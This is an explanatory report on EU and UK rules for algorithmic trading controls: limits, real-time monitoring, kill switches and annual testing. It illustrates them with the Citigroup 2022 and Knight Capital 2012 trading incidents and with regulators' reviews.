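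The hard blocks worked as designed and stopped more than half of the basket by value. But the limit of $2 billion per order was far too high. The 291 orders that got through averaged about $670 million, more than eleven times the value of the whole basket the trader had meant to sell. After the incident, the firm lowered the limit to $250 million.

The more serious omission was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the firm had not extended it to London. The FCA concluded that this control would have cancelled the entire basket. A hard block on orders above 95% of average daily volume would also have cancelled it. The London desk applied that block to orders sent straight to a venue but not to those sent through its algorithms.

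Even the $4 billion block would have caught only very large mistakes. It would have let through a basket mistakenly entered at $1.4 billion, the amount the algorithm actually sold. A firm must set a hard block above its largest legitimate trades, so it still needs soft blocks to catch smaller errors, and traders have to take them seriously.

Limits on message rates seem to have caused most of the suspensions after selling began. The FCA mentions 226 such suspensions. A control that suspended trading in a share after a large price move stopped only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The firm had loosened this control from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets more volatile, and did not review it again until after the incident. The FCA found that the 5% setting would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales.

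The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after 30% discounts for settling. Together the fines were larger than the trading loss, unlike Knight's penalty. The PRA's fine also covered wider weaknesses between 2018 and 2022, which the regulator had repeatedly warned the firm about. For example, the firm tested its systems separately instead of following an order through all of them, which could have revealed gaps between the controls.

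### What supervisors found at other firms

After the flash crash of May 2022, ESMA and the national authorities sent questionnaires on pre-trade controls to a sample of firms. ESMA (2024) then announced a more detailed exercise for 2024, covering how firms set limits and use hard and soft blocks, who oversees the controls, and what happens when firms outsource trading to countries outside the EU.

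ESMA reported the results of a review of pre-trade controls in July 2025. Most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). ESMA's 2026 briefing repeats this finding without giving figures, so it is hard to know how many firms had weak controls or how weak they were.

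Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, gave more detail on its part of the exercise in *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers* (2025). It found that firms had generally implemented the required controls, but in very different ways. At some firms the compliance function appeared to have no role in the controls. At one, even the risk management function took no part, which left the controls and their alerts entirely to operational staff. ESMA expects trading, risk and compliance staff to set the limits together, because traders have an interest in loose limits.

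The Finnish findings rest on firms' answers to written questions (FIN-FSA, 2024). These answers can show that a firm has a control, but they are weak evidence that it works. Citigroup, for example, could truthfully have said in April 2022 that it had hard blocks on order size, a month before those blocks let part of a mistaken order through.

A later FCA review of British trading firms had similar results. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the review found that pre-trade controls were generally robust, but that some firms had no clear owner or documentation for them and their compliance staff sometimes had limited oversight.

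### Setting the limits

ESMA expects firms to choose their limits by a documented method that uses quantitative data. They should take into account the type of trading, the instrument, the venue, their risk tolerance, and current prices, liquidity and volatility. They should test the controls before using them and again after any event that casts doubt on them. ESMA also considers it good practice for firms to measure the effect of their own orders on the market during the day and adjust the limits accordingly.

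The 2026 briefing adds advice for firms whose trading signals come from AI. A signal is an output, such as a predicted price rise, on which a trading algorithm acts. A non-deterministic system may produce different signals from the same inputs, so a firm learns less from testing it on past data than it would from testing a deterministic program. ESMA mentions reinforcement learning, deep learning, neural networks and generative AI as sources of such signals, which conventional algorithms often turn into orders without human intervention.

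ESMA advises firms to consider the full range of signals their trading systems are designed to act on when they set their limits. Suppose an AI model rates shares from −10 to +10, and the trading algorithm buys 1,000 shares for each point. In testing, the model never gives a rating above +3, so the largest order is for 3,000 shares. The algorithm would still accept a rating of +10 and try to buy 10,000. The firm should decide in advance whether it could safely send an order that large and set its limits accordingly, rather than assume the model will always behave as it did in testing.

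This is sensible advice, though ESMA gives no formula for following it. Pre-trade controls check the order itself, so they can block an excessive order even if nobody understands why the model produced it. They are less useful against a poor series of trades if each order and the total exposure stay within the limits.

Tight limits also block legitimate orders, which can create risk as well as inconvenience. Citigroup's intended sale in May 2022 was a hedge, so blocking a correct version of it would have left the firm exposed to price changes.

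The PRA also describes an earlier incident at Citigroup that illustrates the problem. In May 2018 a client asked the firm to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The two orders should have cancelled out, but each exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit for a single order, and the exchange rejected both. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and managed to send an order for 2 million shares before the closing auction ended. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

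The exchange's limit was only one cause of this loss. Staff sent the order again without a price limit, and their monitoring system did not link the purchase to the sale. Citigroup later changed its trading system to check orders against each exchange's limits before sending them. The loss was much smaller than the $48 million in 2022 or Knight's more than $460 million, but three incidents are too few to show which kind of error costs more overall. Tight limits may impose many small costs that never appear in a regulator's notice.

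ESMA expects firms to record at least how often each control triggers. A high number could mean that the control catches many mistakes or that it blocks many legitimate orders, so a firm would also need to record how many of the blocked orders turned out to be legitimate.

Citigroup had a reasonable case for loosening its price control in March 2020, when prices were moving so much that a 5% setting could have suspended many legitimate orders. Its mistake was to leave the control at 15% for more than two years without checking whether the reason still applied. If the firm had given the new setting an expiry date, someone would have had to reconsider it, possibly before May 2022.

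## Monitoring, the decision to stop and annual testing

Pre-trade controls cannot catch every fault, because an algorithm can lose a lot of money through orders that are each within the limits. Article 16 of RTS 6 therefore requires a firm to monitor all algorithmic trading under its trading code, including its clients' trading, for signs of disorderly trading. It must do this in real time during the hours when it sends orders to venues. If the firm or its clients trade in several markets or kinds of instrument, the firm must also monitor across them, since a fault may look harmless in each one separately.

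### Who monitors, and how quickly

The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it, and so must the risk management function or another independent risk control function. The trader knows best what the algorithm is supposed to do, but may be reluctant to interrupt a profitable strategy or admit a mistake. The independent monitors may work for an outside company, as long as they do not report to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. ESMA does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of the traders on it. It also considers IT departments unsuitable, because they lack the powers, tools and procedures to challenge a trader.

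The monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds of "the relevant event". They must also alert staff when one of the firm's algorithms or a client's order triggers a venue's circuit breaker. Alerts about possible market manipulation may arrive much later, at the start of the next trading day, or at the end of it if people have to prepare them. Investigators can reconstruct suspected manipulation afterwards, but a runaway algorithm does more damage the longer it runs.

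The five-second limit is less strict than it sounds, because it is measured from the event that triggers the alert, not from the start of the fault. Suppose a firm sets an alert for any position above €10 million in one share, and a faulty algorithm buys €100,000 worth every second. The position takes 100 seconds to reach the threshold, so an alert five seconds later would meet the deadline even though the fault had lasted 105 seconds. An additional alert for an unusual rate of buying could warn the firm much earlier.

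An alert is also useless if nobody acts on it, as with the e-mails Knight's staff did not read. Article 16 requires a process for taking remedial action as soon as possible after an alert, including an orderly withdrawal from the market where necessary. The European Commission qualified this in the recitals by allowing for "a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure", so a firm does not have to pay for the fastest possible response.

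The response can be less than a complete stop. ESMA mentions switching off an algorithm for one instrument, market or client, switching it off entirely, cancelling orders, withdrawing from the market and using the kill functionality. It expects firms to write down in advance what staff should do in various situations, such as when an algorithm repeatedly hits hard blocks. This saves time because staff who receive an alert only have to recognise the situation, not work out a response.

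### Who can stop the trading

RTS 6 does not specify who must decide to use the kill functionality. Article 2 requires compliance staff to have either direct access to it or contact at all times with someone who has access. They must also be able to reach the people responsible for each trading system or algorithm, and must have at least a general understanding of how the systems and algorithms work.

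People outside the firm may notice a fault first, as the New York Stock Exchange did with Knight's. Article 16 requires the monitoring staff to be reachable at all times by the supervisory authority, the trading venues, and any brokers and clearing institutions through which the firm trades. The firm must periodically test these channels, including its procedures for contacting people outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time in an emergency.

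Article 3 requires firms to have enough staff with the technical knowledge to manage their algorithms. Risk and compliance staff need the skill to follow up automatic alerts and sufficient authority to challenge those responsible for disorderly or suspicious trading. Authority to challenge a trader need not include authority to overrule one, so a firm could arguably comply even if its risk officer needed the trader's consent to stop an algorithm. This would be a poor arrangement, because the trader may have caused the problem or may not have noticed it. It would be safer to let either of them stop the algorithm alone and require both to agree before it restarts.

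Nobody can review each order at the speeds these systems reach, but RTS 6 leaves people several other decisions:

| When | What people decide | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading | Whether to deploy the algorithm, and within what limits | Articles 5, 8 and 15 |
| During trading | Whether the totals and patterns look right | Articles 16 and 17 |
| After an alert | Whether to stop one algorithm, several or all trading | Articles 12 and 16 |
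| After a throttle has shut a system off | Whether to turn it back on | Article 15 |

Staff need reliable figures to watch the totals. Article 17 requires a firm to be able to calculate, in real time, the outstanding exposure of the firm, its traders and its clients. The firm must also compare its own trading logs with the records of venues, brokers and clearing institutions, in real time if they supply the data that quickly. The comparison gives staff a count independent of the software that may be at fault. Knight's staff had only an internal screen that fell behind when trading was heavy.

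### How much harm a fault can do before someone stops it

Suppose a firm's limits allow an automated system to take at most *r* actions a second, each no larger than *m*. If *T* seconds pass between the first faulty action and the last, the system can take at most *r* × *T* actions, with a total size of at most *r* × *m* × *T*. The time *T* consists of the time to detect the fault, the time to decide what to do and the time to carry out the decision. This gives an upper bound:

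**Harm before a stop ≤ permitted actions per second × largest permitted action × (detection time + decision time + execution time)**

In trading, the actions are orders, *m* is the largest permitted order value, and the bound is on the value of unwanted trades. The financial loss is usually much smaller. Knight's was around 7% of the value of its unwanted positions.

RTS 6 sets a different time standard for each stage of the response. The alert must come within five seconds of the relevant event, staff must act "as soon as possible", and the kill functionality must cancel orders "immediately". Only the alert has a deadline in seconds, yet the decision may well take longest. If a system can send ten orders a second worth €20,000 each, and the firm needs five seconds to detect a fault, two minutes to decide and one second to stop the orders, the bound on the value of orders sent is €25.2 million.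 Cutting the detection time to one second would reduce the bound by only €0.8 million, while cutting the decision time to 30 seconds would reduce it by €18 million.

Knight averaged about 1,480 executions a second, which shows how expensive a delay can be. The figures below are calculated as if its executions and unwanted positions had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, although the actual pace varied.

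| Time since the fault began | Executions | Unwanted positions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | About 7,400 | About $12 million |
| 1 minute | About 89,000 | About $150 million |
| 5 minutes | About 444,000 | About $740 million |
| 45 minutes | About 4 million | About $6.65 billion |

An alert that just met the five-second deadline would have reached Knight's staff after about 7,400 executions. Even a quick decision, taking one minute, would have let the total rise to almost 100,000. No training could make people fast enough to keep the damage small, so automatic limits have to contain it while they decide.

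A limit on the total is especially useful because the bound then doesn't depend on how long the system runs. If the firm in the first example also capped the system's total purchases at €5 million, the system would reach the cap after 25 seconds and stop buying, even if nobody had noticed the fault. Staff could then take two minutes or two hours to investigate without the purchases growing, although the shares already bought could still lose value.

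The bound holds only if the faulty system cannot get around its limits. The bound must also count everything the fault affects. If 20 algorithms share a faulty component and each may send ten orders a second, the rate to use is 200 a second. The bound leaves out harm to others, such as investors who sell at a price the faulty orders have pushed down.

### Citigroup's alerts, 2 May 2022

The timeline of Citigroup's mistaken basket is precise enough to separate detection from response. The first orders reached the firm's trading algorithm at 8:56:40. Within six seconds the system produced 284 alerts, each for an incoming order worth more than $25 million. The alerts appeared on a monitoring screen for staff to check but did not block anything, and nobody escalated them.

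The team that normally watched this screen was on scheduled leave and had handed its duties to another desk at 8:48, six minutes before the trader typed the figure into the wrong field. According to the FCA, the second desk mainly monitored orders from external clients and did not usually deal with suspended orders from the firm's own traders. When share prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions about the market, called other trading desks and searched the news for the cause. They did not at first connect the fall with an order from their own firm.

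Another team, which Citigroup had set up in 2018 for independent real-time monitoring, used software that filtered out almost all the alerts. The FCA writes that only eight of the alerts about large orders got through, while the PRA refers to eight of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team did not see how large the problem was. It e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

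The trader noticed a problem at 9:07 when checking the desk's total market exposure. The trader expected the desk to gain from rising prices on about $1.1 billion of shares, but the screen showed an exposure of $800 million in the opposite direction, which was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order screen, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10:30.

Detection therefore took about ten minutes, and deciding and cancelling took another three and a half. The firm sold about $1.7 million of shares a second on average. Assuming an even pace, it would have sold only about $110 million if someone had cancelled the basket a minute after the last of the 284 alerts, and it sold roughly $350 million in the final three and a half minutes. These estimates suggest that a cancel button that works the first time is also worth having.

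More alerts would probably not have helped. The PRA records that after its trading incident in 2018, Citigroup recognised that its monitoring tool should rank alerts by value, because staff had been working through them one by one regardless of size. In 2022 the individual alerts still gave no clear overall picture. A single alert that one trader had just sent $189 billion of orders would have been much harder to overlook than 284 separate ones. The automatic limits suspended most of the orders, and the algorithm's gradual schedule slowed the rest.

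The FCA found that the firm had failed to exercise due skill, care and diligence in its monitoring that day. The PRA found that the firm had breached a PRA rule that trading systems must be "fully tested and properly monitored". This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of one of its advisers.

In the EU, the German financial supervisor BaFin also fined Citigroup's German trading firm €12.975 million (*Announcement Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). Zawya, a news site, called it the largest fine under BaFin's consumer protection division. The firm had outsourced the monitoring and management of its algorithmic trading to Citigroup's London firm. BaFin stressed in a press release, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024), that the German firm nevertheless remained responsible for the design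 of its trading system, which failed to detect the trader's mistake. BaFin based the fine on the duty to have appropriate limits and prevent erroneous orders. It did not cite a separate breach of the duties to monitor or test, so the case is only indirect evidence of how strictly EU authorities enforce Article 16.

### Testing before an algorithm trades

Other parts of RTS 6 are meant to catch faults before they reach the market. Under Article 5, a firm must have clear methods for developing and testing its algorithms, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. The methods must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, that it continues to work in stressed markets, and that the firm can switch it off in those markets if necessary. Firms must therefore provide for stopping an algorithm while they are still developing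 it.

Article 6 requires a conformance test to check that the algorithm communicates properly with the venue's system and processes its data correctly. An algorithm with a bad strategy could still pass this test, so its behaviour must be tested too. Article 7 requires the firm to run these behavioural tests in an environment separate from its live systems. The false quotes that Knight generated from test data in October 2011 show why the separation matters. A firm may use a test environment that belongs to a venue, a broker or a software supplier, but it remains fully responsible for the testing.

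No test environment reproduces the live market exactly, because other traders do not react to simulated orders as they would to real ones. Article 8 therefore requires controlled deployment, which means that before an algorithm goes live, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of venues it uses. The European Commission intended firms to set cautious limits and monitor more intensively, even when an algorithm had already worked well on another venue.

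Controlled deployment lowers the maximum harm an algorithm can do while the firm knows least about how it will behave. A new algorithm limited to one order of €1,000 a second could trade at most €120,000 in two minutes, compared with €24 million at the limits in the earlier example. Article 8 does not say how long the cautious limits must stay in place or what the firm must check before raising them. A firm that raised them after one quiet morning would have learned little about how the algorithm behaves under stress.

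### Changes, and small changes that add up

Article 11 requires a person designated by senior management to review each proposed material change to a live system, and larger changes need a more thorough review. The firm must tell the traders in charge, the compliance function and the risk management function about any change in what its systems do. For each material change to its software, Article 5 also requires the firm to record when the change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it consisted of.

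These duties address some of what went wrong at Knight, but they would not necessarily have prevented the failure. A reviewer could have approved the new code, and the firm could have recorded the change correctly, without anyone noticing that a technician had missed one of the eight servers. Someone would also have had to check that the change had reached every server.

ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include introducing new decision rules, changing data supplier, using an algorithm in a new market, retraining a machine-learning component, and changing alert triggers or the logic of the kill switch. ESMA considers it good practice to think about retesting after any of these.

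It also warns that a series of small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests an algorithm only if an update changes its typical order size by more than 10%. If weekly recalibrations each increase the size by 2%, no update requires a test, but after a year the orders are 2.8 times as large. A price collar that measures only from the latest price has the same weakness. The firm can catch the cumulative change by comparing each new version with the last version it tested, as well as with the previous week's.

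This is harder for an algorithm that learns from new data, because its settings may change constantly and those changes may not show how its orders will change. It would make more sense to run the current version regularly on a fixed set of market scenarios and compare its orders with those of the tested version. ESMA does not prescribe a method or say how large a difference should count as material. It does expect firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and bases this on the requirement in Article 2 that compliance staff have a general understanding of the algorithms. That is a broad reading, since a person can understand in general how a model works without being able to explain a particular decision.

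Each year, the firm must assess and validate its algorithms, approval procedures, business continuity plans and overall compliance with Article 17 of MiFID II, as Article 9 requires. The risk management function writes a validation report, the internal audit function checks it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies. The assessment includes stress tests of the trading systems and their controls. ESMA expects firms to go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether they comply with each one, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward subject. ESMA also expects supervisors to check whether the assessment takes the use of AI into account.

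### What the FCA found in 2025

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined these assessments at ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade mainly with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report under the British version of RTS 6, along with supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms to examine particular areas.

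The self-assessments had improved since the regulator's previous review in 2018, and the larger firms generally had the most thorough ones. But some firms had omitted parts of RTS 6, such as the training of compliance staff and the outsourcing of IT. Others had outdated policies or needed to correct known deficiencies more efficiently.

Some compliance staff had the technical knowledge to question developers closely about how an algorithm would behave in the market, while others knew too little to challenge the traders effectively. Most firms kept complete inventories of their algorithms, but some inventories did not name the people approved to operate each algorithm. In an emergency, staff could lose time looking for the right person.

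Most firms had documented procedures for deploying algorithms and a clear definition of a material change, but some had not written the definition down. The FCA praised firms that checked for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. At some firms a senior manager had to approve every change, however small. This also partly addresses the problem of accumulating recalibrations, although a manager who approves hundreds of tiny changes may stop checking them carefully.

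Testing was more uneven. Some firms simulated invented scenarios, some replayed past periods of market stress, and others did both. The best firms added new periods of stress to their test data soon after they occurred. Weaker firms' simulations were unsophisticated or did not seem to cover a wide range of market conditions. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some did not understand very well how the suppliers had developed the algorithms.

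The findings on deployment were more positive. Firms introduced algorithms slowly and in stages. The FCA described the use of small pilot trades in the live market, closely examined by staff, as good practice. Many firms reviewed an established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one before using it in a new market.

These results come from only ten firms, and the FCA mostly wrote "some" or "many" firms instead of giving numbers. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's answer to a freedom of information request, shows that it used attestations, which are formal confirmations that a firm has made or will make improvements, with just two of the ten. This suggests that it considered most of the weaknesses manageable. However, the published findings don't cover how quickly staff responded to real-time alerts or whether they had practised stopping an algorithm. Those were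 the weak points at Knight and Citigroup, and a supervisor would learn more about them from an unannounced drill than from a firm's annual report on itself.

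## Kill functionality: cancelling open orders and dealing with the positions that remain

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel "immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted ..." at any or all of its trading venues. The European Commission calls this kill functionality, which sounds broader than it is, because Article 12 deals only with open orders. Other articles cover shutting down the algorithm, managing the positions that remain and starting again.

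### The wording of Article 12

Article 12 requires a firm to "be able to" cancel its orders but does not specify when it must cancel them. The duty to act comes from Article 16, which requires remedial action after an alert, and Article 17, which requires appropriate action whenever a post-trade control is triggered. A firm that had a working kill functionality but did not use it during a fault would breach those articles rather than Article 12.

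The rules do not define "immediately" in seconds, though they set a five-second limit for alerts. Some delay is unavoidable, because the cancellation has to reach the venue and the venue has to process it. A sensible reading is that the firm should add no avoidable delay after the decision to cancel. A second approval, or a queue of ordinary messages ahead of the cancellations, would be hard to defend.

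The words "as an emergency measure" distinguish this power from routine cancellations, which market makers send all day as they update their quotes. RTS 6 does not define an emergency, but its Article 14 requires the firm to have a policy on using the kill functionality. RTS 7, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), also requires venues to cover this policy in their conditions for members. Within those conditions, the firm decides what counts as an emergency. It should set the criteria in advance and in terms that staff can check quickly, such as a position above a stated amount that nobody can explain.

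"Any or all" means that the firm must be able to cancel orders selectively. Suppose it has 12,000 open orders, and a faulty algorithm sent 300 of them. The firm can cancel those and leave the other 11,700 in the market only if it knows which 300 they are. Otherwise, it must either cancel everything or search for the faulty orders while they continue to execute. Article 12 therefore requires the firm to be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order it has sent.

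The list does not include the server or router through which an order passed. At Knight, the old code at first ran on only one of eight servers, so labelling each order with its server would have allowed the narrowest stop. A firm whose algorithms share components would do well to record which components handled each order, though Article 12 does not mention them.

Article 12 only gives the firm power to cancel orders that it has already submitted and that are still "unexecuted". A switch that cancelled all of these orders but left the algorithm running would satisfy the wording of Article 12 but achieve almost nothing, because the algorithm may respond to the loss of its orders by sending new ones.

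### One decision, but not necessarily one button

Large firms often have several trading systems, bought or built at different times. ESMA states in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm does not have to integrate them so that a single button can cancel all orders, in all kinds of instrument, for the firm and its clients. The functionality can consist of both procedures and switches, adapted to the firm's systems, but "a single decision" must be able to result in the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them.

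This is a reasonable compromise, since software that connects every system could itself fail or cancel orders by mistake. But it makes the stop depend on people. Suppose a firm decides to cancel its orders and phones three operators, who must each press a switch. If two respond within ten seconds and the third takes 90, the orders in the third system stay open for a minute and a half, so the withdrawal is hardly immediate. The firm can find out how long its procedure takes only by practising it.

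American regulators and firms had the same discussion in October 2012, when the SEC held a roundtable in response to Knight's losses. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012) reported that Anna Ewing, chief information officer of the exchange operator Nasdaq OMX, supported kill switches but warned against thinking of them as "the big red easy button". *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the US securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, says the participants agreed on the idea of kill switches but not on how to implement them. SEC chair Mary Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be better. The panelists wanted several layers and thresholds, and time for communication and explanation before anyone triggered the switch.

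Both sides had a point. A blunt switch can do unnecessary harm, and a year later the Risk.net article *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns* reported warnings that such switches could backfire. But Knight's system was trading so fast that, at that morning's average pace, a five-minute conversation would have added about $740 million to the unwanted positions. A firm can avoid some of this conflict by stopping a narrow part of its trading at once and then discussing whether to stop the rest.

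### The steps of a stop

RTS 6 does not prescribe a sequence for an emergency stop, but the way orders work suggests one:

1. Block new orders from the affected algorithms.
2. Cancel the orders that are still open.
3. Confirm with each venue that it has cancelled them.
4. Find out which orders executed in the meantime.
5. Decide what to do with the resulting positions.

The block on new orders should come first, and it should sit outside the algorithm, since a faulty program may not respond to an instruction to stop. Some exchanges combine the block with the next step, cancelling open orders. CME Group's *Kill Switch* describes such a tool at CME, a large American derivatives exchange. In one step, the tool rejects all further orders and cancels all open orders for some or all of a firm's session identifiers, the codes under which the firm connects to the exchange. CME provides the tool to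 clearing firms, which guarantee other firms' trades and can give those firms access to it.

How selectively such a tool can stop trading depends on how the firm has set up its connections. If five algorithms share one session identifier, a switch that works by session stops all five or none. *Stop button for Trading Participants*, from the German derivatives exchange Eurex, describes a similar limit. A member can stop an individual trader's identifier, but the stop applies to every identifier in the same subgroup. It deletes their open orders and quotes and prevents them from entering new ones. Trading software may offer other ways to limit a stop. *Trading Kill Switch MiFID II*, a guide from the software supplier Trading Technologies, explains how a risk administrator can disable trading for all users, one user or one account.

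The Eurex stop also bars the affected identifiers from entering off-exchange trades. This is sensible while the fault is active, but it prevents the firm from using them to sell unwanted positions. Staff need another identifier, outside the subgroup, to trade by hand.

Confirmation is a separate step because a request to cancel can fail or arrive too late. CME's tool sends a message for each order it cancels, with a code for the reason. But when a market is closed, the tool does not affect its "good till" orders, which stay valid beyond the trading day. Such an order could remain in place after an evening stop and execute when the market reopens. CME tells firms to contact its support staff to confirm the status of their orders, and offers its risk management services only on a best-efforts basis. A firm should therefore count an order as open until the venue has confirmed its cancellation.

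A firm may also lose its connection to a venue, or cut it deliberately because nothing else works. It can then no longer send cancellations, so its orders may stay in the book unless the venue removes them. Many venues offer a cancel-on-disconnect function that does this. RTS 7 requires venues to have members test the function before they deploy or substantially update their access or their algorithms.

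The function does not work in the same way everywhere. Trading Technologies' *Cancel on Disconnect Support* compares exchanges inside and outside the EU:

- Cboe cancels orders on disconnection by default.
- The Australian exchange ASX makes the function optional for orders of various durations.
- Borsa Istanbul by default suspends the orders instead, and the firm cannot reinstate them.
- BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange, does not support the function.

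Pulling out the network cable is a reliable emergency stop at some venues, but at others it makes the trader lose control of its orders.

A heartbeat timer protects against connections that fail silently. Binance, another cryptocurrency exchange, describes one in *What is the Auto-Cancel All Open Orders (Kill-Switch) feature?* The market maker's system sends a short message, or heartbeat, at regular intervals, perhaps every 30 seconds, and each one resets a countdown. If the countdown runs out, the exchange cancels all the market maker's open orders. With a 60-second countdown, orders could remain for up to a minute after the last heartbeat. The timer also does not protect against an algorithm that trades badly but keeps sending heartbeats on time.

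### How long the cancellations take

Suppose the firm with 12,000 open orders has to cancel all of them. It has 3,000 at each of four venues, and each venue accepts 1,000 cancellations a second. Cancelling the orders one by one takes three seconds if the firm's software works on all four venues in parallel, and twelve seconds if it deals with one venue after another. With a mass-cancel function, the firm sends one message to each venue, and the delay depends mainly on how fast the messages travel and how fast the venue acts on them.

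Some orders will execute in the meantime. Suppose each order is worth €5,000 and has a 1% chance of executing in any second it remains open. If the firm cancels *N* orders at an even rate over *D* seconds, the average order stays open for half that time, so the expected number of executions is roughly:

**Orders executed during the stop ≈ *N* × chance of execution per second × *D* ÷ 2**

For the parallel cancellations, this gives 12,000 × 0.01 × 1.5, or 180 orders. A mass cancellation removes all the orders together after an assumed delay of 0.05 seconds. The table also includes a case in which the firm's own message limit caps its cancellations at 500 a second across all venues.

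| Method | Time until the last order is gone | Orders executed meanwhile | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mass-cancel message per venue | 0.05 seconds | 6 | €30,000 |
| Individual cancellations, four venues in parallel | 3 seconds | 180 | €900,000 |
| Individual cancellations, one venue after another | 12 seconds | 720 | €3.6 million |
| Individual cancellations under the firm's own limit | 24 seconds | 1,440 | €7.2 million |

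The formula slightly overstates the figures for longer delays, because an order can execute only once. But it is too optimistic when prices are falling, because mainly the firm's buy orders execute and the purchases accumulate instead of being offset by sales. The orders closest to the current price execute first, so a firm that has to send individual cancellations should start with those.

The firm's own message limit could therefore make the stop take eight times as long as it would at the rate the venues accept. The delay gets worse if a faulty algorithm has already filled the queue. With 5,000 of its orders waiting and a limit of 500 messages a second, the first cancellation would leave ten seconds late, behind the orders the firm wants to prevent. The firm can avoid this by emptying the queue when it blocks new orders, giving cancellations priority, or keeping a separate message allowance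 for them.

RTS 7 also requires venues to limit the number of orders each member sends per second, but they need not publish the exact figure. The article on that limit refers only to orders, but elsewhere RTS 7 counts cancellations among the messages that use up a venue's capacity. A firm should ask each venue whether cancellations count towards its limit before relying on a calculation like the one above.

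Individual cancellations suit a narrow stop better than a mass cancellation, which is meant for a wide one. To withdraw only the 300 faulty orders, the firm would send 75 cancellations to each venue, which takes less than a tenth of a second at 1,000 a second. If a technical problem prevents the member from deleting its own orders, it can ask the venue to cancel them.

### Positions that remain after the stop

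Cancelling open orders, however quickly, does not undo completed trades. In the slowest case in the table, the firm has stopped successfully but still has €7.2 million of trades it did not want. Only the venue can cancel completed trades, and it does so only in limited circumstances.

Even an automatic safeguard may act only after trades have taken place. Eurex (2026) describes a function that withdraws a market maker's quotes when too many of them execute in a short time, but only after the exchange has finished matching the incoming order. If a market maker sets its limit at 100 contracts while quoting 500, a single incoming order could execute against all 500 before the quotes are withdrawn.

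The firm therefore has to establish what positions it holds. Article 17 requires it to run its post-trade controls continuously, including an assessment of its market and credit risk based on its actual exposure. For derivatives, the controls must cover the maximum long and short positions and the overall position of each strategy. Article 17 also requires the firm to compare its own records with those of its venues and brokers. After a stop, this comparison reveals executions that the firm's own system missed, and staff who skip it may sell shares the firm does not have.

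Next, someone has to choose between keeping the positions, hedging them and selling them, quickly or over time. A fast sale ends the uncertainty but may push the price down, while a slow one costs less in normal markets but leaves the firm exposed for longer. Article 14 requires alternative arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions but does not specify which option the firm should choose. It could hardly do so, because the right choice depends on the size of the position and the state of the market.

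Cancelling orders can also increase a firm's risk. Suppose a strategy has bought €10 million of shares and has open orders to sell index futures of the same value as a hedge. If the firm cancels everything, it is left holding the shares without a hedge, and a 3% fall in the market would cost it about €300,000. Staff need to see which open orders are hedges before they choose what to cancel, or be ready to replace the hedge by hand straight afterwards.

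### What a kill functionality could have saved at Knight

A mass cancellation alone would have done little at Knight, because the faulty router would have kept sending new orders. Cancelling open orders and blocking new ones together would have capped the positions at whatever they had reached. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) does not give the number of orders open at any one time, so nobody can calculate how much the cancellation itself would have saved.

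The savings depend almost entirely on when the stop occurs. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the $6.65 billion of positions and the $460 million loss built up evenly over the 45 minutes.

| Time of the stop | Unwanted positions | Estimated loss | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:35 | About $740 million | About $51 million | About $409 million |
| 9:45 | About $2.2 billion | About $153 million | About $307 million |
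| 10:00 | About $4.4 billion | About $307 million | About $153 million |
| 10:15 | About $6.65 billion | About $460 million | None |

These are rough estimates. Trading was slower in the first minutes than later, so an early stop would probably have saved more than the table shows. The percentage cost of a forced sale may also differ between small and large positions.

Even if Knight had stopped at 9:35, it would have lost several times the penalty the SEC later imposed. A kill functionality could not have prevented the first trades, but a cumulative check on each parent order could have blocked nearly all the unwanted ones.

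It is also uncertain whether a better switch would have stopped Knight's trading earlier. Within weeks of the accident, Australia's securities regulator proposed requiring an off switch that would immediately shut down runaway programs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC may take stock market tip from Australia* (2012). But the SEC did not find that Knight was physically unable to disconnect the router. The obstacles it described were that Knight lacked procedures and that its staff could not quickly trace positions.

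Other parts of RTS 6 might therefore have helped more than the cancellation power. Staff could have used the labels that Article 12 requires on each order to trace the problem to the router. A written policy under Article 14 could have required them to stop the router before looking for the cause. Uninstalling the new code would then have done no damage, because the old code would have had no connection to the market.

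Soon after the accident, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago also listed a kill switch among the measures that could have reduced Knight's losses, along with limits on order rates, positions and losses, as Markets Media reported. Those limits can work without human intervention, which made them more valuable than the switch because Knight was trading so fast.

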